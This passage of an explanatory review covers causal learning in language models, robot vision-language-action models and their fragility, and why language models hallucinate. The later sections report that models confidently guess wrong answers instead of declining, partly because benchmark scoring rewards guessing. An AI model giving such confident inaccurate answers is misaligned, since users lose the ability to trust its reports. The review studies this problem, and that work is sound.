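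Some researchers attribute these failures to the way a system's own actions change its inputs, rather than to causal confusion. Whichever explanation is right, each failure has so far needed either its own fix or repeated, expensive questions to an expert. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* analyses a case in which copying one of the inputs solves the imitation task exactly, so no number of extra demonstrations would remove the shortcut.

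### What a robust agent must have learned

These failures suggest that a system must know what causes what if it is to cope with changed conditions. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a version of this. They consider an agent that makes a decision and receives a payoff, which depends on the decision and on the state of the environment. Someone then intervenes on the environment, for example by fixing a variable, adding a constant to it or choosing at random between several such changes. The agent knows what the change was but can't retrain. Its regret is

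δ = expected payoff of the best policy − expected payoff of the agent's policy

where a policy is a rule for deciding on the basis of what the agent sees.

If the regret is zero after every such change, the agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct a full causal model of everything that influences the payoff, including which variables affect which and with what probabilities. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstructed model is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may omit weak causal connections.

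The proof relies on the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose an agent bets on whether the man will buy ice cream, and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if wrong. With probability q, someone makes the day sunny; otherwise, someone stops him from buying anything. The chance of a purchase is therefore 0.9q. A perfect agent starts betting on a purchase when this chance passes 0.5, at q = 0.556. Anyone who sees where the agent switches can calculate the chance of a purchase in sunshine, 0.5 / 0.556 = 0.9, without any data on weather or ice cream.

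Causal confusion leads to regret. If someone makes the man wear shorts instead of making the day sunny, a perfect agent switches to betting on a purchase at q = 0.5 / 0.575 = 0.87. An agent that wrongly uses 0.77 switches at q = 0.65, so it makes the worse bet whenever q is between these values. At q = 0.75, it bets on a purchase and wins 43% of the time, when it could have won 57% by betting against one.

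The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision must not change the part of the environment that determines its payoff. This covers prediction and classification but excludes a robot that moves things.
- The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, since an agent that can always give the same answer needs no model of it.
- The agent must do well after a very large set of changes, including changes to variables it can't see.
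- The model must include every common cause of its variables, though the agent need not observe them.
- The environment must not be one of the rare, finely balanced cases in which a variable influences the outcome but never affects the expected payoff.

Richens and Everitt expect the result to hold without the restriction on what decisions can change, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper that extends it in this way. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a related theorem for agents that can achieve many new goals, rather than cope with many new environments. The original result also requires agents to be robust to a great many changes, which is harder to relax. No system today comes close to meeting this requirement, and an agent that copes with only a few kinds of change may need much less causal knowledge.

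The theorem concerns what a robust agent has learned, however the agent learned it, so it is not an argument for embodiment. Richens and Everitt warn that rewarding an agent for success may not be enough to produce a causal model, and that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a different treatment. To make good decisions there, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and symptoms, and doctors learn much of this from textbooks.

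Sensors and some freedom to intervene may not be enough in practice either. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) reports that interventions helped models predict the behaviour of larger groups than they had trained on. But it concludes that learning robust causal representations from correlated, low-level sensors is "practically intractable" when the number of interventions is limited.

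Richens and Everitt also show the converse, that a causal model contains enough information to find good decisions after any of these changes. But finding them is a separate step. The taxi model made illegal turns despite its good map of Manhattan.

### Experiments described in text

A language model can learn about causes in its first stage of training, even though it only predicts text, which looks like the lowest rung of the ladder. Much of what people write describes what they did and what happened next, as in medical journal articles about trials and repair forum posts about which fix worked. To predict such text well, a model has to learn causal facts, such as the moon causing tides, and probably some general principles, such as that correlation need not mean causation. Most people also get their scientific knowledge from reading, not from running controlled experiments.

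The comparison with people is imperfect, because people come to their reading with an intuitive sense of cause and effect. Knowing the principles of causal inference also can't replace measurements that nobody made. Still, it is wrong to treat all text as passive observation. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that the data in a scientific paper don't become observational because someone else reads them.

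Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a network trained only to imitate can learn how to experiment. They created small systems of five variables, A to E, with different causal connections each time. An expert program first changed each variable in turn to see what happened, then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and took the best action. The network learned to imitate recordings of the expert. D never influenced E in these recordings, even indirectly, but in the tests the main way to influence E was through D.

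The network ran its own experiments, discovered the new connection and used it to score close to the best possible. Its choices matched the expert's much better than they matched simple rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. In a larger version with ten variables, only five of which mattered each time, it also learned to experiment on only those five, including in combinations it had never seen. However, it needed to act during the test, not just watch.

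Explanations were important in more complicated tasks. In one set of recordings, the object that earned a reward always had a unique shape, colour and texture, so the recordings did not show which feature mattered, and more recordings of the same kind would not have shown it either. Networks that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape when no single object was unique in all three features, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture.

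The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four examples of experiments in which the feature that mattered was always one of two, such as colour or shape. The model could then find and use a third, such as texture, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues expect models with active training to be more robust, and they do not claim that passive learning is as good. Their systems were small, and the recordings came from an expert who experimented sensibly.

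In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) studied counterfactuals, the third rung. They generated 59,049 causal models, each with four variables whose values depended on the earlier variables and on random noise. A transformer learned to predict text in a simple artificial language whose sentences either reported measurements, usually after an intervention, or answered a counterfactual question.

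Answering such a question takes three steps. Suppose V₂ = V₁ + U₂, where U₂ is noise, and that V₁ was 1 and V₂ was 1.2. The first step is to infer the noise, which must have been 0.2. The second is to change V₁ to, say, 3. The third is to recalculate V₂ with the same noise, which shows that it would have been 3.2.

For 1,000 of the causal models, the training data contained only measurements and no answers to counterfactual questions, so the transformer can't have memorized the answers. Its average error on counterfactual questions about these models was 0.016, compared with 2.237 for always guessing the average answer. Butkus and Kriegeskorte also trained probes to read the strengths of the causal connections from the transformer's internal states, with accuracy that varied a lot between connections. In one example, they edited the states to add a connection, and the answers changed as they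 should have for a system with that connection.

This disproves the claim that a system trained only to predict the next token can never reason about causes. It doesn't contradict the hierarchy theorem, because the training text described interventions and gave worked answers for the other 58,049 causal models. The setting is also much tidier than real text, which mixes good experiments with bad ones and seldom states which variables someone controlled. In *Models with a Cause*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2026) found that transformers can also learn statistical patterns needed for discovering causes in synthetic text, but those causes were earlier tokens that influence later ones, not events in the world.

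### Causal parrots and unfamiliar problems

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact was in its training text and repeating it lowered the loss. Such a model would be a "causal parrot", and it would repeat false claims in the same way. For example, a system could discover that higher places are colder by analysing temperatures from many towns, or it could read the statement in Wikipedia. A model that reads it learns a causal fact in the same way as it learns any other pattern in words. Zečević and colleagues accept that this is a loophole in the hierarchy theorem, since the data themselves contain knowledge from a higher rung.

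Their own tests, on models that are now old, give mixed support. GPT-3 gave acceptable answers to 61% of 36 questions about everyday physics. It answered that a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, but corrected this when the prompt presented that answer as what most people say. A model that had worked out the answer from what a kilogram is would have been right without the hint.

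GPT-4 answered 92% of the physics questions acceptably, though some of them may have been in its training data. It also correctly answered all six questions about chains of causes with invented names such as "Quab" and "Blaong", while GPT-3 got none right. GPT-4 could not have learned from its training text whether a Quab causes a Blaong. Even if it learned from text the general rule that causes form chains, it applied that rule to new cases, as a reliable system should, so "parrot" is a misleading description.

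Tiehen raises a different objection. A system that only observes may be unable to see causes, but it can still see the word "cause", so it could learn to answer causal questions well. Tiehen thinks this would show a weakness in the test, because the system would still depend on people who had acted, imagined and written down the results. This is a serious point about whether the system understands causes, but it matters less for robustness, since someone who relies on other people's experiments can still give reliable answers.

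Current language models do well on causal problems they can't have seen before. Leban and colleagues generate each problem from a new hidden causal model, with a story and a table of data. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, irrigation increases soil erosion, and the permeability of the subsoil affects both irrigation and erosion. Nobody has measured permeability, so the language model can't adjust for this confounder. In many of the tasks, it must judge whether the question can be answered from the data, and sometimes the right response is to decline.

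On the set designed to be realistic, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 96.1% of the tasks that had right-or-wrong answers. The next table shows results for some of the models on a harder set, which each model attempted three times.

| Model | Average pass rate | Passed at least once | Passed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.4% | 94.8% | 86.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.4% | 90.7% | 81.4% |
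| GPT-5.5 | 69.0% | 90.7% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.5% | 73.2% | 57.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 47.4% | 75.3% | 32.0% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved the same number of tasks at least once, but GPT-5.5 was much less consistent. The newest models are considerably more consistent than earlier ones, and this can't be due to observing more of the world during the test, because each problem consisted of text and numbers.

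Every model reconstructed the causal connections in the stories almost perfectly, but the models were poorly calibrated. Their most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect could be determined from the data when it couldn't. Even models that got nearly all the answerable questions right declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. The models' 95% intervals also contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, and in three quarters of the misses the interval was centred near the true effect but too narrow.

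### Choosing which experiment to run

Answering a causal question is easier than deciding what to investigate. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output had dropped. A model could run up to 15 experiments on about 25 controls before recommending a fix. The names and units were realistic, but the researchers assigned the controls' effects at random, so models could not rely on knowledge from books. To succeed, a model had to explain the cause and recommend a fix that achieved at least 90% of the best known fix's improvement.

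GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in fewer than 4%, although it had correctly answered 96% of a separate set of causal questions when the questions specified what to compare. Without counting the explanation, Astra's recommended fixes worked 53% of the time, compared with 51% for a simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with output and then tested them.

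The experiment records show that in its first run, Astra tested a control that affected the true cause in 94% of cases, and nearly always tried it in the right direction. But it found a working fix in only half of the cases, and in the failures it usually lacked the right dose or a second control. When models found a working fix, they recommended it 95% of the time. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems that had two independent causes, or those in which a treatment helped one group and harmed another.

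Memory was part of the problem. The models normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. When Chen and colleagues gave Astra the full history, its success rate rose from 41% to 56% without new sensors or more experiments. Doubling the number of experiments also helped, raising Claude Opus 5.5's success rate by 13 points. Unlike passive observers, these models could act on a system and observe the results, through text alone, but they often failed to choose the experiments that would have revealed the answer.

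## Language models trained with robots and simulators

Robots and simulators can provide records of actions and their results, which photographs and ordinary video rarely do. Whether training on these records makes a language model more reliable is a separate question from whether the robot systems already trained on them are robust. If a system that learned from physical tasks fails when someone rewords a command, adding physical training is unlikely to fix the same weakness in a chatbot.

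### Experience from simulated homes

In *PIGLeT*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) connected a language model to a small network that had learned how things behave in a simulated house. The simulator has 125 types of object and 20 actions, such as heating and throwing. It tracks 42 attributes of each object, including its temperature and whether it is broken. A scripted program carried out household tasks in the simulator and produced 280,000 records of actions that each changed at least one object. The network learned from these records to predict an object's attributes after an action, given its attributes before.

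The researchers then joined this network to a language model with 117 million parameters, using only 500 examples that had English descriptions. The combined system, PIGLeT, received the state of the objects and a sentence such as "The robot throws the vase", and had to predict every attribute of each object afterwards. It was right 81.1% of the time, compared with 64.2% for T5-11B, a text model about 100 times as large that was trained on the same 500 examples.

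Nearly all the difference came from objects that were missing from those examples. PIGLeT scored 80.2% on these and T5 scored 59.1%, compared with 83.8% and 79.5% on objects that the examples covered. PIGLeT had been trained on the missing objects in the simulator, while T5 had been trained only on text about them. Zellers and colleagues also trained a version of PIGLeT whose language model was given no sentences containing words such as "mug". Its accuracy on the missing objects was still 73.4%, so most of what PIGLeT learned about them must have come from the simulator.

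This shows that simulated experience can help a system interpret sentences, but the comparison with T5 wasn't matched. PIGLeT had learned from 280,000 records of exactly the kind of change the test covered, while T5 had seen 500. The records consisted of labels such as "Hot", not camera images, so the researchers could have written them out as text and trained T5 on them too. The language model in PIGLeT also didn't learn the physics, which stayed in the other network. When the language model had to work out the effects of actions without that network, accuracy fell to 53.9%.

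In *Language Models Meet World Models*, Xiang, Tao and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned four language models, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, on experience from VirtualHome, another household simulator. They collected two kinds of record. For the first, a search program tried actions until it reached a goal such as a set table, earning 2 points for each part of the goal and losing 0.1 per step. For the second, simulated people wandered about and moved things at random while the researchers tracked where everything went. For fine-tuning, the researchers turned the records into written exercises in planning a chore, naming an activity, counting the objects in a place and tracing an object's path from room to room.

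Fine-tuning on such narrow material can damage a model's other skills. To limit this, they added a penalty for changing parameters that matter for ordinary text:

loss = loss on the exercises + λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the original value of a parameter, θᵢ is its new value, and Fᵢ estimates how much the model's predictions of ordinary text depend on it. A change of 0.1 adds 0.1λ to the loss if Fᵢ is 10, but only 0.001λ if Fᵢ is 0.1. The model therefore learns the exercises mainly by changing parameters that have little effect on its predictions of ordinary text.

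The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J improved from 30.4% to 67.0% on counting. On path tracing, its score rose from 33.9 to 98.7 out of 100, compared with 59.5 for the ChatGPT of the time. Its perplexity on general text rose slightly, from 3.44 to 3.54, and the largest rise among the four models was 7%. So the models kept nearly all of their general language ability, but the training did not improve it. The models also made better plans when the prompt contained irrelevant details, such as a television being on while someone makes coffee, which is a modest gain in robustness.

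Most of the gains seem to have come from practice on each task. When Xiang and colleagues left path tracing out of the training of GPT-Neo, the smallest model, it scored 29.9 on that task, about the same as before any training (30.8), compared with 85.9 when they included it. Leaving out planning lowered the planning score from 49.7 to 14.5, which is below the original 21.3. Counting was an exception and improved more when its own task was left out. If the models had gained a general understanding of objects and rooms, practice on one task should have helped more with the others. The counting questions also list everything that someone put on the table, so they can be answered from the text alone. Invented stories of the same kind might have worked just as well, and a matched comparison would have to include them.

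### How a robot model turns an instruction into movements

Developers train vision-language-action models on recordings from real or simulated robots, usually without converting the recordings into written exercises. At each step, the model receives a camera image, an instruction such as "put carrot on plate" and often the robot's joint angles, and processes them together.

Some models then predict movements as tokens, in the same way as words. Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *TwinBrainVLA*, describe a common alternative called flow matching. Training starts from a recorded movement a₁ and random noise a₀, both lists of numbers, and blends them in some proportion t to give aₜ. An extra network v learns to predict the direction from the noise to the recorded movement:

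loss = ‖v(aₜ, t, H) − (a₁ − a₀)‖²

H stands for the model's internal states after it processes the image and the instruction. If the recorded value for one joint is 1.0 and the noise is 0.2, the correct output for that joint is 0.8. To act, the system starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps until it has a short sequence of movements. The robot carries these out, takes a new picture and starts again.

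The recordings usually come from people operating the robot by remote control. The loss measures only how closely the model copies the recorded actions, not whether the robot completes the task, such as putting a carrot on a plate.

### What robot training does to language

Training on robot recordings alone can destroy a model's ability to answer questions. After Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B this way, its score on POPE, which asks whether a given object is in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Guessing yes or no would score far higher, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, even if it still recognized the objects. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a similar model could no longer converse coherently even when the prompt contained only text.

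Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, attribute the damage to the difference between robot recordings and the web data the model was originally trained on. They describe the robot's movements in ordinary language, which makes the new data similar enough to the web data that training a small add-on to the model is sufficient.

A more common remedy is to mix ordinary pictures and text into the robot training. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports that 3.4% of its model's training tokens were general vision-language data, included for this reason. Mixing doesn't always work. When Yu and colleagues trained a model on equal amounts of robot data and general questions about images, its scores still fell sharply.

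*Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) compared two robot models with PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which both were built. PaliGemma answered 53.8% of general questions about photographs correctly, π0-FAST answered 9.9%, and π0.5, whose training had included language tasks, answered 8.2%. The robot models also did worse on questions about scenes in which robots work. On the spatial questions about these scenes, accuracy fell from 21.7% for PaliGemma to 5.7% for π0-FAST and zero for π0.5. If handling objects taught a model things about them that it could put into words, one would expect it to improve on these questions.

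Aissi and colleagues were able to restore much of the lost ability by combining the parameters of the original model and the robot model. For each matrix of parameters W, they computed

W = W_original + Σ αₖσₖuₖvₖᵀ

The terms σₖuₖvₖᵀ are separate components that add up to the whole change robot training made to the matrix. Each αₖ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of its component to keep. Setting them all to 0 gives PaliGemma, and setting them all to 1 gives the robot model. The researchers used captions and robot recordings to learn a value for each αₖ and left everything else fixed. When they instead averaged the parameters of PaliGemma and π0-FAST, the resulting model couldn't complete any robot tasks.

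The combined version of π0.5 answered 48.7% of the general questions correctly. It completed 88 to 93% of the tasks in three sets, compared with 88 to 96% for π0.5 itself. A model can evidently control a robot without losing its language skills. But the combined model was worse than PaliGemma at all three kinds of question about robot scenes, so it had recovered old skills but showed no sign of gaining new ones.

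Other projects have avoided serious losses from the start. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 is a version of the language model Gemini that plays video games by watching the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. Its training mixed recordings of human gameplay with Gemini's original training data. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) reports that this mixture was crucial for preserving the model's other skills, and that the model kept its core reasoning abilities. The model in *Embodied-R1.5* (2026), which was trained on embodied reasoning, lost little on seven general tests of vision and improved on two of them, MMMU and ScienceQA. This is the most encouraging evidence that embodied training helps more generally, but the tests measure how well the model understands pictures, not how reliably it answers questions in text.

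### What text and web data do for robots

There is better evidence that training on text and web images helps robots. *π0.5* (2025) reports that leaving web data out of training for the model of the same name made no significant difference on the main tests of household tasks. But the robot became significantly worse at following commands about kinds of object that were not in its robot training. The developers suggest that web data had given the model broad knowledge of physical objects, which it could use when a command named something new.

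This result is compatible with π0.5's poor answers to questions about photographs if robot training damages a model's ability to answer in words more than it damages the knowledge the model uses to act.

SIMA 2 likewise follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although its gameplay recordings had only English instructions. It can also interpret an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji as an instruction to chop down a tree. Its predecessor had learned language only from the instructions that came with the recordings, and could handle only the vocabulary in them. SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate, though the two systems differ in many ways besides language.

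A general-purpose model can steer a robot without any robot training. In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli and Martins (2026) sent pictures from a small wheeled robot to GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since superseded, which replied with commands to advance, reverse or turn. The robot started facing a wall and had to find and touch a toy penguin. It succeeded in four of five attempts, and in the fifth it got stuck against a table leg. In one attempt, the robot drove so far forward that the penguin left the picture, and the model correctly inferred that it was now to the left. A few moves later, the model mistook a different penguin in the distance for the target. When the robot had to knock the penguin over, it fully succeeded in only two of five attempts. The experiment was very small, but it shows that a model can make simple inferences about the effects of movement without having learned them from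 a body of its own.

### Robots under changed conditions

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects on a table. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten robot models on these tasks after changing one thing at a time, such as the position of the main camera, the arm's starting pose or the wording of the instruction. The table below shows the percentage of tasks that some of the models completed.

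| Model | Standard | Camera moved | New starting pose | Instruction reworded | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 92.5 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 90.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 67.7 |

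Moving the camera or changing the starting pose, ordinary changes that a person would hardly notice, lowered success by about 60 points on average across the ten models. The models did fairly well with extra objects on the table, but much worse when the object they needed was in a different place. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorized positions instead of learning to recognize what the task required.

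Comparing OpenVLA-OFT with and without a wrist camera is a rare test of what additional observation does for a robot. After the main camera moved, the model completed 59.7% of tasks with the wrist camera and 16.8% without it, because the wrist camera still had its usual close view of the objects. When the starting pose was new, the version with the wrist camera did slightly worse than the one without it.

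Rewording the instruction lowered the success rate by 14.0 to 49.7 points, or 25.3 on average, which was less than most of the other changes did. To check whether this meant the models were fairly good with language, Fei and colleagues gave some of them no instruction at all. On one set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate hardly changed. When they replaced the target in the instruction, for example asking for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task.

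A model that ignores its instructions will pass any test of consistency under rewording. Such a test therefore needs to be paired with a second test, in which the meaning changes and the model must change its behaviour to pass. Chatbots need both kinds of test too, which is why versions of the car wash questions in which a small edit removes the obstacle are useful.

Newer models do somewhat better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0, a robot model built on the vision-language model Qwen3.5-4B, completed 96.75% of the standard LIBERO tasks and, without further training, 80.0% of the 10,030 altered versions. With reworded instructions, it completed 83.9%, about the same as the best of the ten models from 2025.

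### Commands in different words

Even when a robot model responds to language, a small change in wording can greatly change how often it succeeds. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that π0.5 always succeeded in a simulated kitchen when the instruction was "switch on the stove", but only 2% of the time when it was "switch on the hot plate". They also tested a version of π0 that other researchers had trained on rephrased instructions to make it less sensitive to wording. It succeeded 69% of the time with "purple eggplant goes on the sponge" and 8% of the time without the word "purple". Writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised its success rate by 44 percentage points.

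π0.5 showed this sensitivity mainly on tasks that developers had fine-tuned it for. Complicated wording reduced its success on those tasks from 97% to 47%. On other tasks, it succeeded about half the time whether the wording was standard, natural or complicated. Watts and Cui also compared pairs of instructions that differed by one edit. The edit made a significant difference, of at least 18 points, in 44% of the pairs for fine-tuned tasks and 5% of the pairs for other tasks. Chance alone would produce about 5%. They suggest that the model had memorized particular phrases during fine-tuning and made little use of the instructions' wording on other tasks. So more robot training on a task raised success with the usual wording but left the model dependent on that wording.

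Much of π0's difficulty with new tasks came from the wording of the instructions. With standard instructions, it did 21 points better on tasks whose objects were named in its training language than on tasks with unfamiliar words. Using the best wording found for each task shrank the gap to 3 points.

They then had a language model use the results of thousands of trial phrasings to write 10 to 20 rules, such as never changing "plate" to "dish". Another language model applied the rules to each new instruction before the robot started. With Claude applying them, π0's success on requests written by ordinary people rose from 23% to about 28%. π0.5's success rose from 93.6% to 97.8% on fine-tuned tasks and did not change on other tasks. The gains are fairly small, and the researchers tested only two robot models, both in simulation. Still, it is striking that the repair was to have a language model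 translate people's requests into the few phrases the robot model could handle.

### Copying demonstrations and learning from trials

Nearly all of these robot models learned by copying recordings. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* calls such training passive, because someone else selects the data, and contrasts it with how animals learn by trying things out. A model has to try actions itself to make the interventions that can expose causal confusion, so the failures of models that learned by copying don't show that trial and error would fail too.

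SIMA 2 learned first from recordings and then from practice. For the practice, SIMA Team gave it tasks, each with a starting point in a game and an instruction, and rewarded it when a program confirmed that it had completed them. In a further experiment, one Gemini model proposed tasks in an unfamiliar game and another scored the attempts, and SIMA 2 learned new skills there without human demonstrations. It could also use some of its abilities in games it hadn't trained on. However, SIMA 2 differs from its predecessor in its language model and recordings as well as its practice, so its overall success doesn't show how much the practice contributed.

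LIBERO-Plus makes a closer comparison, between OpenVLA-OFT and RIPT-VLA, which is the same model with additional training by trial and error. In this training, the model attempts the tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. It made almost no difference to robustness. RIPT-VLA did slightly worse than OpenVLA-OFT after six of the seven kinds of change and slightly better under new lighting, and none of the differences was larger than 3 points. This was probably because RIPT-VLA had practised in the standard scenes, where memorizing positions works well, so the trials did not discourage memorization. Practice with moved cameras and displaced objects would better test whether trial and error can improve robustness.

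Robots and other embodied agents that work with language still don't often use the results of their actions. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, examined 105 papers on such agents and found only 30 (28.6%) in which an observed result led to a revision that changed what the agent did later. Some systems assume an action worked and update their record of the world without checking. Others check, including one that plays Minecraft and treats a language model's suggestion about what an action will do as confirmed only after trying the action.

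Guo and colleagues also looked at whether the papers had shown what language contributed. In 85 of the 105 (81.0%), a matched comparison separated the claimed contribution from its main alternative explanation. A robot's overall success is not enough to show that it understands language better. In one case, researchers kept the vision-language model the same and changed only the part that produces movements, and success changed substantially. The audit is limited because one author did most of the classification and the papers are not a representative sample. It also covers what language does for embodied agents, while far fewer studies have measured how embodiment affects language.

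Waymo's driverless cars show that a system trained on physical data can be reliable in everyday use. Waymo's analyses have found that the cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. However, when a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many of the cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic.

Physical training alone can't explain the safety record, because the cars also rely on detailed maps, several kinds of sensor and a company that decides where they may drive. But the record shows that a system can be much safer than people on average and still make a mistake few people would make.

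## Feedback without a body and the other causes of unreliable answers

Robot models that copy recordings fail partly because their training rewards matching a movement, whether or not the robot has understood the command. Chatbots may have a similar problem, with much of their unreliability coming from how developers train and score them. If so, dependable feedback of any kind could make them more reliable, even without a camera or a body.

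### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for this view in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Their explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate its training text, and some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. Suppose the text states people's birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those statements are about people whose birthday appears only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing then estimates a 20% chance (200/1,000) that the next such statement would be about somebody new. A model that imitates the text will produce a date for that person too, and the date will nearly always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove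 that a well-calibrated model must get at least about this share of such facts wrong after the first stage.

The proof also covers models trained on images. Images would reduce these errors only if they supplied the missing facts, and footage of a stranger doesn't reveal their birthday. But the finished system need not make these errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never make anything up if it used only a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know".

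Developers could teach a model to admit ignorance in the second stage, and the other half of the argument is that their tests discourage it. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess is right with probability p, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

which is better than nothing however small p is. Even a random birthday, with a chance of 1 in 365, beats an honest answer. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. The expected score of a guess is then

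p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, an error costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 60% sure should expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, and one that is 80% sure should expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2.

Penalizing errors can have a large effect on test scores. For example, two models might each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One declines to answer the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 of them right. The guesser scores 64 to the other model's 60 if errors aren't penalized, but only 28 if each error subtracts a point.

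Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave it partial credit, but possibly less than it gave an answer with made-up details. They also reprint OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy well after the first stage of training but less well after reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and learns from rewards. Missing observations can't explain why the match got worse between those stages.

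It is hard to dispute that such tests reward guessing. Whether they cause most of it is less certain, because Kalai and colleagues did not change the scoring in an experiment and measure the result. Damani and colleagues did something close to this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). They had a model state its confidence q with each answer and gave it a reward of

r − (q − r)²

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 30% chance of being right can expect −0.27 if it claims to be 90% confident, and 0.09 if it claims 30%. Training with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse. Training with this reward improved it without lowering accuracy, including on kinds of question that were not in the training. That is good evidence that scoring matters, since the improvement required no new observations.

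### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built its AA-Omniscience benchmark around the same concern. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that marking without penalties gives models, and the companies that train them, a reason to attempt every question. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. In the autumn of 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy. Its "hallucination rate", as defined on the page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is

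wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

So a model that answers every question, and is never partly right, has a rate of 100% however much it knows.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum reasoning effort, guessed 59% of the time when it didn't have the right answer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. All four models take images as input, so access to images can't by itself explain why one guesses about fifteen times as often as another.

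Images may still have an effect. The four models differ in nearly everything else, and each might guess more if it had been trained without images. They may also have had very different amounts of visual training. Carbon takes video and speech as well, so someone could argue that richer observation explains Google's low rates.

A comparison within one model makes that less likely. Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort, although the model had presumably observed the same things in training. Longer reasoning may have led it to an answer that seemed good enough to give. OpenAI's rate also fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that September. OpenAI's main models had already accepted images as input for years.

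Skill with the physical world also doesn't prevent guessing. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 79, on an early version of the company's test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. It was also the most consistent of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested on easy questions. A model can evidently be consistent on questions it can answer and still guess on obscure facts.

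A low rate doesn't imply much knowledge, either. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters had a rate of 8%. Argon got about 48% of the questions right and rarely guessed, so it left about half of them without a full answer. Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% right and had the best net score, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. So it got about 12% wrong, or more than half of the questions it failed to answer correctly. A user might prefer Fable if they can easily check an answer and Argon if they can't.

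Some signs suggest that penalties on a prominent leaderboard affect competition between developers. The benchmark counts towards Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models, and the company's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Argon's strong result in that ranking partly to fewer hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues wanted this kind of change, but it has not produced steady progress, since GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than GPT-6 Astra did.

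### Grounding without a body

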